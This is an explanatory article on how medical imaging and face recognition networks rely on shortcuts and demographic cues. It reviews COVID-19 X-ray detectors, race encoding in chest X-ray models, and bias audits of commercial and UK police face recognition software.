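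A network's performance can fall for reasons other than its use of a shortcut, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Using simpler networks did not improve generalisation, and neither did counting Spanish X-rays as positive only when a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The second check matters because a patient can test positive for the virus and have normal-looking lungs, whereas images chosen for scientific papers probably show obvious disease.

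### Finding the cues

The team used feature attribution to look for the shortcuts. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an X-ray x with reference images x′, here COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. It moves in small steps from the reference image to the X-ray and tracks how each pixel affects the output f along the way. The score for pixel i is the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

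over many reference images and over values of α between 0 and 1.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should, but others highlighted the left-or-right markers, arrows drawn on the image, or the image's edges. In one COVID-19 X-ray, the strongest evidence was in the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm stood out. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system might seem to work well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only after looking at many.

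Such maps do not show which features of a region matter, so DeGrave and colleagues also trained two image generators, one to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and one to do the reverse. They trained two more networks to distinguish the generated images from real ones, which pushed the generators towards realistic output. The training objective also penalised any difference between an original X-ray and the result of applying both conversions to it. This encouraged the generators to leave everything else about the patient unchanged.

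The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of disease. They also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The detectors usually switched to the opposite diagnosis when given the altered images, so they must have relied on something the generators had changed. But each generator changed the lungs, markers and borders together, so this test does not show which of them mattered.

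To test the markers' effect directly, the team swapped them between one positive and one negative X-ray. The detector's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive X-ray and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Pasting anything into an image might disturb a network, so as a control they also swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score more. In a similar test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive training images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

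These experiments show that the detectors used markers and positioning, at least on the images tested. A change of this size on a few images is not enough to determine how much of the detectors' overall accuracy depended on these cues. The attribution maps were still useful because they showed the researchers which parts of the image to edit.

Inspection sometimes helps even less. Ben Ahmed and colleagues retrained a network with some images from new sources, and its accuracy on those sources improved. They then used Grad-CAM, another attribution method, to check whether the network now relied on the lungs, but the maps were inconclusive.

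### Shortcuts that pass an external test

DeGrave and colleagues' most important argument is that an external test can also miss a shortcut. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, and a network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, sex will help it predict COVID-19 at both, and the external score will look like evidence that it recognises the disease. Zech and colleagues had already described a similar danger. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might then do well on stored X-rays from every hospital but fail in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung do not have a tube yet.

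The evidence that this happened in the COVID-19 detectors is mixed. DeGrave and colleagues trained separate networks to recognise sex and projection (whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front), and both worked well on X-rays from the other dataset. The detectors could therefore have used such shortcuts, but this result does not show that they did. The evidence on positioning is stronger, because the shoulder experiment showed that a detector used it, and average images from the collections showed a similar difference in positioning in both datasets.

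They conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, because half of that performance disappeared on external data and some of the rest must also have come from shortcuts. This is plausible, but it assumes that shortcuts accounted for all of the lost half, and nobody measured how much of the remainder they accounted for. One could measure this by comparing only patients of the same sex, with the same projection and similar positioning, and seeing how far the external score falls.

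The formula for sorting by hospital gives a rough estimate of the AUC a model could get from such a cue. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, retrained ten published designs on X-rays from 25 British hospital centres and tested them at a hospital trust in Leeds that had supplied no training data. Staff use the front-to-back projection for patients too ill to stand in the usual position. In the training data, 83% of the positive X-rays and 65% of the negative ones had this projection, so projection alone would give an AUC of 0.59. In Leeds, 61% of the positive X-rays and 53% of the negative ones were of men, so sex alone would give 0.54. The best network reached 0.78 there. Cues like these could explain part of that result, but neither comes close to explaining all of it.

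The ten networks did about as well on this external test in Leeds (AUCs of 0.65 to 0.78) as on new patients from the original hospitals (0.63 to 0.75). The results still showed signs of a shortcut. The best network wrongly reported COVID-19 more often in front-to-back X-rays, and attribution maps highlighted heart monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. Cropping the images to the lung area made the errors on front-to-back X-rays more frequent, so cropping is not a reliable fix.

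The best network's AUC fell to 0.71 on a Spanish dataset in which every X-ray had the usual back-to-front projection. A drop would be expected if projection had been helping the network. But the Spanish dataset also defined COVID-19 differently, requiring a positive test within a day of the X-ray, while Harkness and colleagues had allowed several weeks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of projection.

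Adding more patients from a hospital that shares the shortcut does not help. A tester who suspects the shortcut can build a fairer comparison, and looking inside the network can suggest what to compare. In these studies, internal inspection was more useful for suggesting comparisons than for deciding whether a network was safe.

### Diagnosing patients from silence

The problem extends beyond images and the pandemic. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, examined five collections of speech recordings that researchers use to develop tests for depression, Parkinson's disease and speech disorders. Earlier work had found that a classifier could identify Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings in one well-known collection. Jouaiti and Ma used software to cut out the speech, joined the remaining pieces, and trained classifiers on the result.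 They also trained classifiers on the full recordings and on only the first second, which often contained no speech by the participant.

The table shows their results for features from wav2vec 2.0, a network that produces general-purpose representations of speech. The measure is a weighted F1 score, which is the average of each group's F1 score, weighted by the group's size.

| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Speakers | First second | Silence only | Full recording |
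|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a motor speech disorder | 15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so the classifier was given the recording site to predict instead of a diagnosis. It did so slightly better from silence than from speech. As with the X-rays, the place of origin is easy to recognise, and it becomes a shortcut to the diagnosis if patients and healthy volunteers are recorded in different places.

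The evidence about diagnosis is weaker than the paper's general conclusion suggests. Each test set contained about a fifth of the speakers, which for TORGO means only three people. In the depression data, 76% of the participants were not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would give a weighted F1 score of about 0.66. The silence score of 0.74 is not far above that. With one of the other feature sets, silence and full recordings scored only 0.67 and 0.66, so they may have matched because neither helped much. On MDVR-KCL, the classifier needed the speech. Silence can also contain breathing, which dysarthria affects, so some of the sound outside speech is relevant to diagnosis.

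Jouaiti and Ma also tried feature attribution on TORGO, using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features according to their average contribution. The most important features concerned loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. Adjusting all recordings to the same loudness, which should have removed this shortcut, did not lower the score of the classifier trained on silence (0.92, compared with 0.90 before). Other features became important for full recordings. Correcting the cue that an attribution method highlights may therefore lead the next classifier to rely on another.

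The silence test is a partial-input baseline, and researchers have also used such baselines on X-rays. According to Jouaiti and Ma, one study found that covering the lungs did not reduce the accuracy of some COVID-19 detectors.

### Failures in research and harm to patients

All these results come from research, and none of the studies documents a patient harmed because a model used a shortcut. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the COVID-19 detectors was probably "rare or nonexistent". Doctors usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test, and hospitals were wary of liability. Several hospitals installed one of the detectors, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

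The closest example to a failure in practice is a trial at 12 hospitals in Minnesota, reported in *A Prospective Observational Study* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021). The trial ran a COVID-19 detector on new patients' X-rays as they arrived. The network was restricted to the lungs to avoid shortcuts. Its AUC was above 0.95 on public datasets, in which the positive and negative images again came from different collections. It was 0.80 on later patients from the same hospitals, 0.76 and 0.72 at two outside hospital systems, and 0.70 in live use over 19 weeks. The live test included only patients without a known infection, who may have been harder to diagnose. The hospitals recorded the scores for research and the paper reports no injury, but doctors who relied on the public-data result would have trusted the tool far too much.

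Models can also perform well in live use. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* describes a pneumonia detector that developers adapted with more than 4,000 X-rays from their own institution before using it at a national COVID-19 screening facility. Its AUC on live data was 0.95, and the hospital used it to decide which X-rays radiologists should read first. Its task was easier than the Minnesota tool's, because it was judged against radiologists' readings of the X-rays, whereas the Minnesota tool had to predict the result of a virus test. Training and using a model at the same institution also avoids many differences between hospitals, but the model could still rely on a shortcut specific to that institution, which would stop working if, for example, the institution replaced its scanners.

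The lack of documented harm is only weak evidence that no harm has occurred. A missed pneumonia looks the same in a patient's record whether the model overlooked a faint shadow or relied on a marker, and someone would have to examine the model to find the cause. Hospitals have also had few established ways to report such errors. In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, extended its incident-reporting network to errors involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

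## When a network can read a patient's race from an X-ray

An X-ray carries information about the patient's age, sex and race as well as about the hospital, and a diagnostic network could use any of these as a shortcut. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, tested classifiers' outputs and found that the classifiers underdiagnosed (wrongly declared healthy) patients from under-served groups, such as Black and female patients, more often than others. In 2022, a team that included several of the same researchers showed that networks can recognise race from X-rays, which looked like a possible explanation. Researchers still dispute whether being able to read race from a network's representation predicts that the network will treat groups unequally.

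### A signal that nobody could locate

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large American collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and one from Emory University. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.98 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two collections. For chest CT scans it was 0.96, or 0.87 to 0.90 on outside scans, and for mammograms it was 0.81. Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from such images.

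The team then looked for the cue the networks were using. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a patient's diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached only 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, which are mostly bone, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR. Networks trained on fine detail alone still worked when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell the image was an X-ray. In most cases, one ninth of the image was almost as good as the whole. Covering the regions that attribution maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. Attribution had helped with copyright tags and X-ray markers because those cues sit in one place, but the cue for race apparently does not.

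How well a network can predict race depends on the kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks accurately predicted age and sex from heart ultrasound, but predicted race less well and transferred poorly between institutions. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between the groups. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives AUCs from 0.642 to 0.986 for recognising a patient's group across eleven combinations of medical dataset and patient attribute.

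Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparity in diagnosis, but they also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. That claim goes further than their experiments. The very high AUCs came from networks trained to recognise race, while the evidence for networks trained to recognise disease was that race could be predicted from their features with a linear probe.

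### The objection that encoding is not use

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argued that such a probe cannot show whether a network uses race in its diagnosis. Suppose the network's last hidden layer produces two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and that the diagnosis depends on h₁ + h₂ while race can be read from h₁ − h₂. A probe could then read race perfectly from the same two features the diagnosis uses, but raising h₁ and lowering h₂ by the same amount would change the probe's output without changing the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

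They trained probes for race on four networks of the same design, using CheXpert. The table gives the AUC for recognising each group.

| What the network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

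The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, so it cannot have learned to use race for diagnosis, yet the probe predicted race from it as well as from the disease networks. A network trained on race, sex and disease together scored about 0.17 higher on race. Learning to detect disease therefore does not seem to have strengthened the encoding of race much, if at all.

To test whether the disease networks treated racial groups differently, the team resampled the test sets so that the groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rates of disease. Before resampling, among patients with a finding, the CheXpert network wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients and 20% of White patients "no finding". The MIMIC-CXR figures were 25% and 19%. After resampling, they were 20% for both groups in CheXpert, and 21% and 20% in MIMIC-CXR. The disparity remained for pleural effusion, which is fluid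 around the lungs. The CheXpert network detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after it.

Age may explain part of the first disparity. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average, and the network's features placed younger patients closer to "no finding". This explanation does not reduce the harm to sick young patients whom the network labels healthy.

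The team also inspected the features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which they vary most. In the disease network, the main direction separated sick from healthy patients and showed no visible pattern by race. In the network trained on all three tasks, disease and race lay mostly along perpendicular directions, as in the example with h₁ and h₂. In a statistical test, however, the disease network's output for pleural effusion differed between Black and White patients. Glocker and colleagues reasonably concluded that they had no strong evidence that the networks used race and that they might have missed weak links, but this does not explain the difference in effusion outputs.

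### Encoding strength and fairness at new hospitals

A probe could still be useful without proving that a network uses an attribute, if networks that encoded the attribute strongly later tended to be unfair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested this with six collections of chest X-rays. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined), six training methods, twelve settings and three random starts. They used a linear probe to measure how strongly each network encoded the attribute, and defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in how often the network missed disease.

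On the internal test, networks that encoded a demographic attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Each correlation rests on far fewer networks than the headline number, roughly 25 to 35 judging by the published p-values.

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues found that fairness on the internal test was a poor guide to fairness at new hospitals. Across the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the two was negative in five and below 0.5 in another three. They then imagined a developer who has only internal data and must choose one network from those with good overall accuracy. For each selection rule, they measured how much the chosen network's fairness gap on external data exceeded that of the fairest available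 network. Over 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute, choosing the network that encoded the attribute most weakly gave a smaller excess on average than choosing the one with the smallest internal gap. Of the six training methods, the best on average was one that penalises a network when a second network can recognise the patient's group from the first network's features.

Here, inspecting the representation gave a better early warning than a behavioural test, which few of the studies of real datasets can show. However, that test was internal, and the evidence about race is thin. Of the five external collections, only CheXpert records race, so only 8 of the 42 combinations can involve race, all at one site. The p-value for the comparison, about 10⁻⁹³, doesn't measure the strength of the result, because it compares 1,000 resampled averages for each method and drawing more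 of them would make it smaller.

### What else could produce the correlation

Encoding and unfairness can rise together without one causing the other, because some networks learn more than others. A network that has learned little will encode little about its patients and make similar mistakes on all of them. Yang and colleagues excluded networks with an AUC below 0.7, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Age adds another difficulty, because enlarged hearts and fluid are more common in older people. Learning to recognise these signs makes age easier to read from a network's representations, whether or not the network uses age.

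The gap also depends on the decision threshold. Suppose healthy patients' scores average 0 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and sick patients' scores average 1.5 higher in each group. If all the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC is 0.86 in both groups. But with a shared threshold of 1, the network wrongly flags 16% of healthy patients in A and 27% in B, and detects 69% of sick patients in A and 82% in B. The 0.4 difference in scores might come from race or from anything else that differs between the groups.

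Classifiers with similar AUCs across racial groups often have unequal error rates. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine public networks in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. Within each of two hospitals, no classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups. But the share of patients wrongly flagged differed significantly between groups in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other, by a median of 12 and 6 percentage points respectively. The same pattern appeared when they pretrained networks on racially balanced data, and even when they used a network with random weights. Error rates can therefore differ even if the network hasn't learned to represent race. The classifiers may still have used race, since Glocker and colleagues could also read race from a network with random weights.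 Because of small group sizes, the tests could have missed AUC differences of 0.06 or more.

There is one situation in which readable race should matter a great deal, namely when the training labels are themselves biased. A network's prediction for an image x can be written as

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x),

where y is the diagnosis and a the patient's group. Imagine two groups of equal size, and an image with signs that doctors labelled as disease 90% of the time in group A but only 45% in group B, because they missed half of B's cases. If the network can recognise the group with 98% certainty, it predicts 0.89 for a patient in A and 0.46 for one in B. If it cannot recognise the group at all, it predicts 0.68 for both, so the error is shared rather than cured. An internal test would not reveal the problem, because its labels contain the same mistakes. *The Role of Subgroup Separability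 in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports from theory and experiments that disparities do depend on how recognisable the groups are when the data is biased.

### Removing the information

Changing how strongly a network encodes an attribute such as race, then measuring the effect, gives better evidence than a correlation. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* uses extra training tasks to vary the encoding and checks whether fairness changes with it. More recent studies delete the attribute from a trained network's features.

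In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much a linear classifier depends on each of 24 patient attributes in MIMIC-CXR. They used linear regression to predict each feature from the attribute, subtracted the prediction, and retrained the classifier on what was left. A larger fall in AUC means the classifier had depended more on the attribute.

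| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that CheXzero, an X-ray model, encoded race better than radiologists could recognise it, and that its underdiagnosis rates varied more between groups than theirs did. When Kim and colleagues removed information about race from the model, its AUC fell by only 0.0013, and the AUC gap between racial groups barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070.

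These results count against the simple view that a network that encodes race will use it, and that using it makes the network unfair, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Kim and colleagues measured the gap as the best group's AUC minus the worst group's, which is above zero by chance whenever groups are small. In the same collection, Lotfinia and colleagues found a median gap of 0.060 and calculated that chance alone would produce 0.046, and deleting race cannot close a gap that is mostly noise. AUC also doesn't detect the kind of shift that makes error rates unequal at a shared threshold. Finally, the method removed only linearly encoded information about race, so a more flexible probe could still read race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91.

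In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased age, sex and race together from the features of two medical image networks, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They then trained small classifiers on the edited features and measured the classifiers' error rates. The table shows each group's underdiagnosis rate in CheXpert minus the comparison group's rate.

| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
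|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black, compared with White | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

Erasure lowered overall AUC by 0.01 to 0.02. The improvement for patients under 40 was consistent across three random starts, so these classifiers had probably used information about age. The result for race is inconclusive because the confidence interval for BiomedCLIP included zero and RAD-DINO hardly changed. Erasing all three attributes at once also makes it impossible to attribute any change to one of them.

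Other interventions act during training. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images made race harder to detect and improved fairness, although this also changes much else that a network learns. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proved that removing group information has fundamental limits when the test data resembles the training data. Discarding information cannot improve the best possible prediction on the same kind of patients. Any gain in accuracy must come from a change in the patients, the hospital or the labels, which would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that removal helped at new sites.

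### What a successful probe supports

We can learn little about what diagnostic training has done from a probe that predicts race with an AUC of 0.8, unless the same probe does clearly worse on an untrained network or one trained on photographs. In Glocker and colleagues' experiment, the AUC differed by at most 0.01 between the diagnostic network and the one trained on photographs.

A failed probe is somewhat more informative than a successful one, because a network cannot use information it does not encode. But flexible probes have to fail as well as linear ones. After Askari and Golnari's erasure, a linear probe for sex on RAD-DINO had an AUC of 0.68, while a small neural network still reached 0.99.

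Probe accuracy is also a poor way to decide which attributes to investigate. In Kim and colleagues' data, ranking by probe accuracy would put sex ahead of heart failure, although the classifiers depended on heart failure at least 18 times as much as on sex. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly an attribute and a finding are associated in the patient records, was a better guide. It explained about half of the variation in dependence, and adding probe accuracy explained less than one percentage point more. As with the hospitals, counting labels was more useful than probing the network, though nobody has yet tested this ranking of attributes on another hospital's records.

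A developer who has several equally accurate networks but no data from the hospital where one of them will run can reasonably choose the one that encodes race most weakly. Once labelled X-rays from that hospital are available, the developer can directly measure whether error rates differ between groups at the intended threshold. This comparison may also point to a remedy that takes less work than retraining, since Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group first.

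## Commercial and police face recognition

The X-ray researchers could inspect the networks they studied, but outsiders can usually see only the outputs of commercial face recognition products. By testing those outputs, outsiders found that the products made far more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. The products were already on sale by then, so it matters whether inspecting the networks could have revealed this earlier.

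### Three products that classify faces by sex

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in 2017 that label a face as male or female. It first checked the skin types of people in two existing benchmarks, using dermatologists' six-point scale. People with lighter skin made up 80% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse, and 86% of Adience. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

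They therefore built their own benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin types. Darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men each made up 21% to 30% of the portraits. The table shows the share of each group that the products misclassified.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
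|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that tested on IJB-A would have seen little of this. If each group's error rate stayed the same, the overall error rates on IJB-A's mix of people would be 2.2% for Microsoft, 3.3% for Face++ and 5.1% for IBM. Splitting the results by skin type alone would also have hidden that Face++ did equally well on darker and lighter men.

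The European portraits were sharper than most of the African ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the 437 South African portraits, which were of similar quality for all groups. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the portraits showed lighter women, but even a true error rate of 11% for that group would probably have produced at least one mistake. The test does not explain why the products failed. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that some facial shapes or styles of dress and hair, which vary with skin colour, may have been rare in the training data, which none of the companies disclosed.

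Earlier tests of outputs had found parts of the problem. According to Buolamwini and Gebru, a 2012 study found that face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. A 2015 US government test found that all nine gender classifiers it examined were less accurate for women. It used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten countries was in Africa or the Caribbean, so it could not have revealed the errors on darker-skinned women.

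All three companies soon released new versions. Microsoft said it had collected more varied training and test images. Raji and Buolamwini retested the products on the same portraits in 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. The difference suggests that the companies improved because the first audit had made their errors public, although they may also have tuned their products to a benchmark they knew about.

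### The UK police search tool

British police use face recognition for a different task, identifying people. They submit an image of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone, and the software returns the most similar custody photographs from the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that police run about 25,000 of these searches a month and that the database holds some 19 million such photographs. Cognitec released the version police use in 2020 and has released several updates since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

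The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) describes a test of this version. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 photographs, mostly custody images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and the software ranked it first in all but three.

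In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was false. The rate of false matches depends on the threshold, which sets how similar two faces must be to count as a match.

| Threshold | Correct matches | False: Black women | False: Black men | False: Asian women | False: Asian men | False: White women | False: White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
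| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a setting of 0.80, the false-match rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for White volunteers. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. That ratio is imprecise because the figure for White women at 0.80 is based on very few false matches. At 0.70 the ratio is about 5 to 1, but most searches for Black women who are not in the database return a false match.

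The Home Office has not disclosed which threshold the police use, but it reported that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. Based on the laboratory's figures, that means a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

A false match puts the person in the custody photograph at risk, and that person is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the search image. The laboratory estimated the ethnicity and sex of the people falsely matched if the search images followed national arrest figures. Asian men were 7% of the people arrested but would make up 27% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70. Black women were 1% of the people arrested and would make up 9% of those matches. The estimate assumes a database with equal numbers from each group, as in the test, so the real shares will differ.

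### What the police did with the warning

Officials knew about the problem well before December 2025. Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office tested the software in 2022, a year after installing a new algorithm, and found more false matches for women than for men and differences between racial groups. Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the council reversed the order a month later. The ICO, the data protection regulator, first heard of the bias in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

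Some of the lost leads may have been correct. On the laboratory's good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only about 7 in every 100 correct matches, but the loss could be much larger with blurred CCTV images. Nobody seems to have published how many correct leads were lost at the fairer setting.

As of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches, though the number of people they had questioned by mistake is unknown. A year later, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know they should treat a match as a lead, not as evidence. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results. The algorithm was also still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings come from Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises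 a Guardian article.

In the United States, searches of still images have led to wrongful arrests. In 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after software wrongly matched a still from a shop's surveillance video to his driving licence photograph. Other misidentifications involve live systems, which compare passers-by with a watchlist. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, is suing the Metropolitan Police because officers held him for 30 minutes after cameras wrongly identified him. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes customers whom shop staff wrongly accused or told to leave in 2025 and 2026. In one case, a London supermarket's system had raised an alert about somebody else and staff approached the wrong man. The supplier, Facewatch, blamed human error in that case and in another in Cardiff. A few incidents like these cannot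 show whether the software makes more mistakes on some groups.

Results for live systems and newer software are better. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused its live system after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) reports that two later tests found no sign that the system falsely identified any group disproportionately, but found differences between groups in how often it recognised people on the watchlist. The Home Office has bought replacement software for the national database from Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that this software has settings at which accuracy is high and does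 not vary significantly between groups.

At a threshold of 0.85, all the Cognitec software's false matches involved Black women and Asian men. The laboratory considered the differences too small to be statistically significant with 401 volunteers, but that does not rule out bias.

### Weak activations as a warning sign

Serna and colleagues published InsideBias in 2020, three years after the *Gender Shades* tests. The method assumes that a network responds more weakly to faces from groups that were rare in its training data. For each filter (pattern detector) in a convolutional layer, InsideBias averages the activations over the image, and it keeps the highest of these averages, λ. It then averages λ over the images from each group and computes

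Λ = λ of the group with the weakest activation / λ of the group with the strongest.

If Λ falls below a chosen threshold, the method classifies the network as biased. Serna and colleagues recommend using the last layers, where they saw the largest differences.

Serna and colleagues trained eight small gender classifiers, four of each of two designs, on 18,000 faces each. The faces came from three groups. People in group A had ancestors from East Asia, those in group B from sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and those in group C mainly from Europe. Six classifiers received 90% of their training images from one group and 5% from each of the others. The other two received equal numbers from each group. Serna and colleagues measured accuracy on 18,000 new images, but computed the activation ratio from only 15. All eight classifiers classified those 15 faces correctly with almost complete confidence,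 so their answers alone did not reveal any bias.

| Design | Main training group | Accuracy gap between best and worst group | Activation ratio Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | A | 1.6 points | 0.83 |
| VGG | B | 1.8 | 0.69 |
| VGG | C | 4.3 | 0.82 |
| VGG | Balanced | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | A | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| ResNet | B | 3.6 | 0.85 |
| ResNet | C | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| ResNet | Balanced | 0.8 | 0.99 |

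Both balanced networks have higher ratios than all six biased ones, which is encouraging for a test that needs 15 photographs, but the margin is small. Serna and colleagues do not give a value for the threshold, and someone who had seen only the VGG networks might reasonably have chosen 0.88, which would miss two of the three biased ResNets. The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms, because it used only two balanced networks and one set of 15 faces.

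The ratio is a poor guide to how serious the bias is or which group it affects. The network with the lowest ratio, 0.69, had one of the smaller accuracy gaps, and the one with the largest gap had a ratio of 0.82. In three of the six biased networks, the group with the weakest activation was not the one with the lowest accuracy, so choosing the group with the weakest activation worked about as well as picking at random between the two rare groups. For example, the VGG network trained mainly on group A had almost the same activation for group B (2.89) as for group A (2.90), yet it was least accurate on group B.

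### Could inspection have found the bias earlier?

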